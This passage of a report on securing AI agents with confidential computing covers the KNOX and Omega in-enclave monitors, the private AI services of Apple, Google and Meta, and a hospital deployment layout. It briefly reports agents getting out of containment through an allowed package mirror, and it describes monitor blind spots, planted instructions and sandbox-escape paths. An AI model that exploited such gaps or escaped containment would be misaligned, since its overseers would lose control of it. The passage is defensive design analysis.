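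Omega calls for the most caution because its prototype ran without AMD's privilege levels, which the design relies on to protect the trusted parts of the machine from the agents. Bodea and colleagues estimated that the privilege levels would add very little time, but that estimate doesn't show how well they would withstand an attack. Ryoan, Erebor and Omega all leave hardware side channels out of their threat models.

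### Monitoring a workload that the host can't read

The operator can't scan a confidential workload's memory for malware because the host can't inspect it. The Consortium acknowledges that the platform also can't check the workload's integrity while it runs. The encryption that protects patient records from an administrator would also hide an agent writing an exploit.

One approach is to put a monitor inside the protected area and attest it. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes such a system, built on Intel's TDX and an H100 so that regulators could check an agent's behavior without seeing its weights. A planning model reads the user's request before the agent sees any outside documents and lists the tool calls the task should need. The monitor then compares each call and its parameters with the next entry on the list, and blocks the call if it doesn't match. Each action's record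 contains a hash that depends on the earlier records, and the hardware signs the last hash, so nobody can remove an action without being detected.

In a test, KNOX blocked every tool call that departed from the plan and added less than 1% to the running time, not counting the time added by confidential computing itself. But the tools were simulated and returned placeholder answers. An exact list of calls is also a poor fit for the hospital's agent, because the agent uses each result to decide what program to write next. Duddu and colleagues accept that blocking harmless departures may make an agent less useful.

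A monitor inside the protected area also misses some activity. KNOX's monitor can't observe the system calls a tool makes while running, and on its own it stopped only 48% of unauthorised ones. Adding ordinary operating-system restrictions, including seccomp, stopped them all. However, the hardware's report doesn't directly prove that the kernel installed those restrictions.

Some rules also take judgement to apply. KNOX uses a language model to decide whether sharing personal data would break European or American privacy law. It blocked every unlawful disclosure by two of the three agent models tested, but only 82% of those by the third.

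Omega's monitor uses policies that people write in advance, such as a list of permitted email addresses. In tests, attacks that succeeded at least 90% of the time without the policies never succeeded with them, although for one type this depended on the user refusing a suspicious action. One model completed 99% of its tasks when nobody attacked it and 81% when the policies were blocking attacks. A hospital would probably accept that loss if its staff could write policies for every task.

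The operator can also watch the edge of the network, which doesn't require access to memory. It can record where data goes, how much leaves and when, but it usually can't read encrypted requests. Duddu and colleagues suggest that KNOX could contain agents like OpenAI's by allowing network system calls only when a task needs them, but those agents got out through a package mirror that they were allowed to use.

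These replies help the hospital watch its own agent more than they help an operator watch a dishonest customer. A model owner can make a monitor part of the approved image and withhold the key from any machine without it. This doesn't work for an open-weight model, which has no key to withhold. The operator could rent out confidential machines only to customers who accept a monitor, but those customers would have to trust it with their data.

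### Apple's, Google's and Meta's private AI services

Three large companies use these techniques to promise that even they can't read what people ask their AI.

Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple promises to use the data only to answer the request and then delete it. It also promises that its administrators will have no way to see the data and that singling out one user will be impractical. Apple publishes the server software for inspection and records each version's measurement in a public log. The user's device sends requests only to servers running software whose measurement is in the log. Researchers can test the software on a Mac, although only part of the source code is public.

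Google makes a similar promise for Private AI Compute, introduced in 2025, which runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips. The security company NCC Group audited the system and found a timing leak that might identify users in some conditions, and attestation flaws that could disrupt the service. NCC Group concluded that the design greatly limited the risk of data being exposed unless Google as an organisation decided to expose it.

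Meta's Private Processing handles AI requests in WhatsApp using AMD's confidential virtual machines and NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. Trail of Bits audited it in 2025 and found that the attestation report didn't cover everything that affected the machine at start-up, so an insider could have added settings after the measurement and made an apparently genuine machine run malicious code. Trail of Bits then reviewed Meta's fixes. ANSSI cites the audit as a source of realistic attacks that designers should consider. Sardar and colleagues say that Private Processing's encrypted connections remain open to relay attacks.

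ANSSI argues that the provider of any "confidential service" keeps full control of it and that users can never meaningfully attest it. That seems too strong for Apple's service, where the device checks a published measurement before it sends anything. But users still have to trust closed parts of the system that they can't rebuild.

*Double Blind Evals* (2026) argues that closed firmware in AMD and Intel processors is less dangerous than it sounds, because every customer gets the same firmware and an operator can't alter it to target one victim. The argument assumes the cloud provider and the chip maker won't conspire. This is somewhat plausible for Meta, which buys its protected hardware from other companies. Apple both makes the chips and runs the servers, so its users depend much more on one company's honesty.

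### ANSSI's caution and the Consortium's case

In *Agentic AI Security is moving fast. Here’s where to start*, an article for the Confidential Computing Consortium, Martinez claims that TEEs "make the underlying infrastructure irrelevant to the trust model". According to the Consortium's submission to NIST, this would be useful because agents keep sensitive conversations in memory for long periods, and owners of data and models hesitate to put either on other people's machines.

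ANSSI recommends confidential computing as an extra layer but not as a defence against a hostile provider, because the technology has too many known vulnerabilities. ANSSI also notes that customers rarely rent just a virtual machine. If the hospital also uses the operator's databases, login system and key service, it has to trust the operator's whole environment again and loses most of the benefit.

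Both bodies would therefore tell the hospital to use confidential computing. They disagree about whether the hospital can then use an operator it doesn't trust, and ANSSI has the better evidence. The attacks on memory modules are enough to show that the infrastructure still matters. The Consortium itself concedes in its submission that TEEs don't protect against all physical attacks and that attested connections vary in quality. Forough and colleagues add that several of the hardware components look mature enough for targeted use, but no widely established framework yet combines them into a complete system for agents.

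### A layout for the hospital

The hospital should start with an operator it would be willing to trust under an ordinary contract, and use confidential computing to reduce how much depends on that trust. A reasonable layout has four parts:

1. **The model** runs in a confidential virtual machine with a confidential GPU, on a server that the hospital rents whole. Nobody can log in to the machine. The model owner checks it before releasing the key, and the hospital checks it before sending records.
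2. **The agent's scripts** run on a second server. Each session gets a new confidential virtual machine without a GPU, and gVisor confines each script inside it. The hospital keeps a few machines started in advance to avoid the 18-second wait.
3. **The credential broker, network proxy and package mirror** run on the hospital's own hardware, beside the patient database. The scripts have no other route out, and the mirror itself stays offline.
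4. **Staff** approve any message that would send patient data outside the hospital.

Deleting each session's machine afterwards follows the advice of *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), which warns that a sandbox shared by successive users can carry data or planted instructions from one user to the next. Running the broker on its own hardware also lets the hospital monitor the agent there by reading every database query, without letting the operator see the queries.

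If a script escapes from gVisor and takes over its guest kernel, it gets the records from that session, but the guest contains no database password or model weights. If the script then escapes through the hypervisor, the host becomes hostile, and the other sessions on the second server rely on memory encryption for protection. The model is on a different server, and the scripts' side can send it only prompts.

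This layout costs more than a single rented machine, and it doesn't prevent physical attacks, wrong doses or a shutdown by the operator. A planted instruction can still make the agent request the wrong records, so the broker should give the agent access only to the records of patients the doctor is treating. When researchers publish a new attack on the chips, the hospital may have to choose between switching the agent off and running it unpatched for months. Doctors therefore need a way to search the records without the agent.
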